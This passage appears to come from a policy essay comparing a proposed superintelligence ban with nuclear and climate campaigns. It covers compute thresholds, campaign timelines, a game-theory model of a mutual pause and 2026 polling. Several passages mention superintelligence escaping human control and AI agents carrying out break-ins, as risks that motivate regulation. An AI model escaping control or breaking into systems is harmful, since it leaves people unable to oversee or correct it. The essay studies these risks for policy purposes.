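After three years, a developer could obey a fixed limit and still train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 operations when the limit was set. That is 27 times the limit and almost seven times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 needed. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^22 by then. After a little more than four years, a developer could train a model as capable as the original limit allowed with fewer than 10^22 operations, and the draft agreement requires no approval or monitoring for runs that small.

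The Sanders–Casar threshold has the same weakness. If Congress left it at 10^25 operations for three years, it would by then allow models that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 operations when the threshold was set. This matters less for a brief pause than for a permanent limit, and the bill also prohibits superintelligence regardless of how much computing it uses.

The yearly factor of three is only an average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computing to about a seventh. The calculation also assumes that research continues, which is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research on better training methods as well as large training runs. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. However, a ban on research is harder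 to verify than a ban on missiles.

A nuclear test ban became easier to verify over time because seismologists got better at detecting underground explosions. A limit on AI would become harder to verify each year unless governments also slowed research, and ordinary computers might eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous model. This is probably the strongest technical reason to doubt that a ban would last. Supporters can also use it to argue for acting early, while dangerous training still needs a large data centre.

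### How long campaigns take

The test ban campaign took six years to win a partial treaty, and Germany passed its first nuclear phase-out law 27 years after the occupation at Wyhl. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of 729 in six years.

Many researchers expect major changes sooner than that. In the Cybernews survey, 22 percent said artificial general intelligence already existed, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 44 percent expected it within five years. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts from independent experts that AI will be able to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. If the campaign for a superintelligence ban, counted from the October 2025 statement, took as long as the test ban campaign, it would win its first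 partial treaty in 2031.

Governments can act much faster once a campaign has built support. Germany's parliament approved the full phase-out less than four months after the Fukushima accident began. The AI campaign has also reached Congress quickly. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill eleven months after the Statement on Superintelligence, while the nuclear freeze took almost two years to get from Forsberg's Call to a nonbinding resolution. But any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and a treaty with China would need a verification system that doesn't exist yet.

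How much a lack of time hurts a ban campaign depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is a few years away, most of the earlier campaigns moved far too slowly to be useful models. About 13 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought it might take more than 25 years, which would be enough time for most of these campaigns to win something.

### Whether a weaker limit reduces the danger

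Campaigners for nuclear abolition could count the 1987 missile treaty as a partial success, because destroying some weapons leaves fewer to use in a war or lose control of by accident. If alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, turns out to be extremely difficult, campaigners for an AI ban could not count a licensing law the same way. Superintelligence could be dangerous even if only one system existed, so a law that slowed development by two years might only postpone the same catastrophe by two years.

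The usual reply is that delay gives researchers time. That time helps only if they solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five years and alignment needs another ten years of research. A two-year delay would make no difference, but a delay of more than five years could prevent the catastrophe.

Since nobody knows either number, any extra year of delay could be the decisive one. If the research were equally likely to succeed in any of the next fifty years, each year of delay would reduce the risk by two percentage points. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but they accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

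The reply is weaker if a limit also slows alignment research. It fails if developers build up resources until the limit ends. Finke points out that companies expecting a fixed-term agreement to expire could prepare for a faster effort afterwards. Meanwhile, public pressure might fall, as it did after the atmospheric test ban.

Partial measures would still reduce other dangers. Stricter testing could prevent break-ins by AI agents even if nobody solved alignment. Inspections and reporting could also be the first stage of a ban, as in the staged agreement Scher and colleagues propose.

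The difficulty of alignment therefore doesn't make a ban easier to get, but people who think alignment is very hard have a better reason to insist on one than nuclear campaigners had to insist on abolition. For people who think alignment is manageable, or who worry mainly about crime and jobs, partial measures are about as useful as they were for nuclear disarmament and climate.

### Developers who want to slow down

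In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Oil companies, by contrast, did not lead the campaign for less drilling. The nearest precedent is DuPont, which supported limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from their replacements. Anthropic has no such replacement for its main product, so Amodei's warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest. He also knows the technology better than most of his critics.

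This support makes a slowdown more likely than the precedents suggest, but it may not help a ban. A company that wants to continue at a slower pace can offer officials restraints it can accept, such as voluntary controls and outside auditors. Officials could then treat the company's proposal as the responsible middle position.

Many AI safety researchers work for AI developers, and outside testers need permission to examine models before release. Moderates who depend on a developer for their salary or for access have a reason not to support a law that would end its main work, and it is harder for them to convince the public that their proposals are independent. The scientists who supported the nuclear freeze through the Union of Concerned Scientists did not need access from missile manufacturers.

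Opponents can use the companies' support against the whole movement by saying that established developers want rules to keep out competitors. This accusation is plausible even when an executive is sincere. It matters less if moderates can get money and technical information from other sources.

### Failed forecasts and missed targets

A missed climate target and a failed AI forecast would affect campaigners differently. If the world warms by more than 1.5 °C, governments have missed the target, but the warming supports the scientists' basic warning. If someone predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and people are still alive in 2031, the warning looks false.

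A warning that doesn't come true may still have been reasonable. A catastrophe with a 20 percent chance of happening would fail to happen four times out of five. But many people would remember only that it didn't happen, especially if campaigners had emphasised the predicted date and left out the probability.

Failed forecasts do not always discredit a policy. Kennedy's fear that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons did not come true, and many people credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If governments adopted an AI ban and no catastrophe followed, supporters could similarly credit the ban, although they would find it hard to prove that the ban was the reason.

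The risk to credibility is therefore greater than in the climate case, but it falls mainly on people who predict the year of a catastrophe. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this risk because it sets conditions and gives no date.

### Fear of a rival and the appeal of a mutual halt

The fear that a rival will continue is almost the same for AI as it was for nuclear weapons. British Conservatives used it against supporters of unilateral disarmament, and Trump defends faster AI development by saying the United States must stay ahead of China. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin with American companies and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, so opponents can attack it much as Conservatives attacked British unilateralism.

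Forsberg's answer in 1980 was to make the halt bilateral. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to show when two rival states might each have a selfish reason to pause. Their model has these parts:

1. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing.
2. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
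3. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that nobody can control the superintelligence. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk.
4. Loss of control costs both states C. If C is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
5. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology.

A state does better by pausing if C is at least as large as the relevant threshold:

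If its rival pauses: C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

If its rival races: C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here B is 0.15 ÷ σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For two equally capable states, q is 0.5, and the formulas give the following results.

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
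| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does. They could settle on a mutual pause, or they could race because neither trusts the other. A treaty with reliable verification would help most in this situation. If one state has a large lead, it could also pause while the follower races to catch up.

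A government that took extinction seriously would value C at far more than 9, so the model seems to imply that it should pause even if its rival raced. That result depends on the questionable assumption that a state that pauses can still win. In the first row of the table, the pausing state has about an 18 percent chance of beating an equally capable rival that races, which lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent.

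A state that really stopped development would give up any chance of winning, and its rival would still create the full 15 percent risk, so pausing alone would never be the better choice. The model is therefore a better argument for a mutual halt, or for developing AI carefully, than for a unilateral ban.

Roussel and colleagues also note that their model leaves out additional countries, repeated decisions, cheating, and choices between a full race and a full pause, and that it treats each state as a single actor, although governments have to win elections. The 15 percent risk is their own estimate, based on surveys of researchers. Two of the team's seven members are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

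They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, international summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so this trend has partly reversed in the country that matters most.

Both sides also have to consider a halt fair, a condition that the nuclear cases add to the model. Forsberg could argue that the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Finke puts the American lead in AI at about seven months, and a halt today would preserve that lead. China might accept such a small disadvantage more easily than a large one. Yet in the model by Roussel and colleagues, nearly equal states are the most tempted to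 race, so the two countries may trust each other least at the best time to negotiate a fair halt.

### Broad support and little attention

Public opinion on AI resembles opinion on the nuclear freeze in 1981, when most Americans already liked the idea but few were campaigning for it. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Pace of the use of AI | 59% "too quickly" |
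| CBS News/YouGov, September | What AI companies should do about the speed of development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac, September | What companies should do until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC, September | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Economist/YouGov, October | Pace of AI progress | 71% "too quickly" |

The Fox News poll preceded the Hugging Face attack by about six months, so a majority was already uneasy before the summer's incidents. The poll questions differ too much to show whether the incidents increased support.

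Outright support for stopping depends heavily on the wording. It was 12 percent when CBS offered a plain choice and 30 percent when Quinnipiac described a halt that would last until companies' systems could be evaluated. The polls differed in other ways, but the gap fits the history of the nuclear freeze, which attracted people who would have rejected an unconditional American halt. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. According to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026), about two-thirds supported the bill shortly before its introduction.

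The support is also becoming partisan. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the CBS poll, only 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. British Conservatives turned against a ban on oil and gas licences in 2023 when their party did, and Republicans could follow Trump in the same way.

Most voters in the November elections had priorities other than AI. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an earlier survey. A member of Congress can therefore ignore a large majority on AI at little risk, as long as few people base their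 vote on it.

Supporters of the freeze overcame this problem by putting their demand on local ballots. In November 2026 American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and approved about 33 that restricted them, according to Landes. But these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local services, and none of the measures was about whether companies should build superintelligence.
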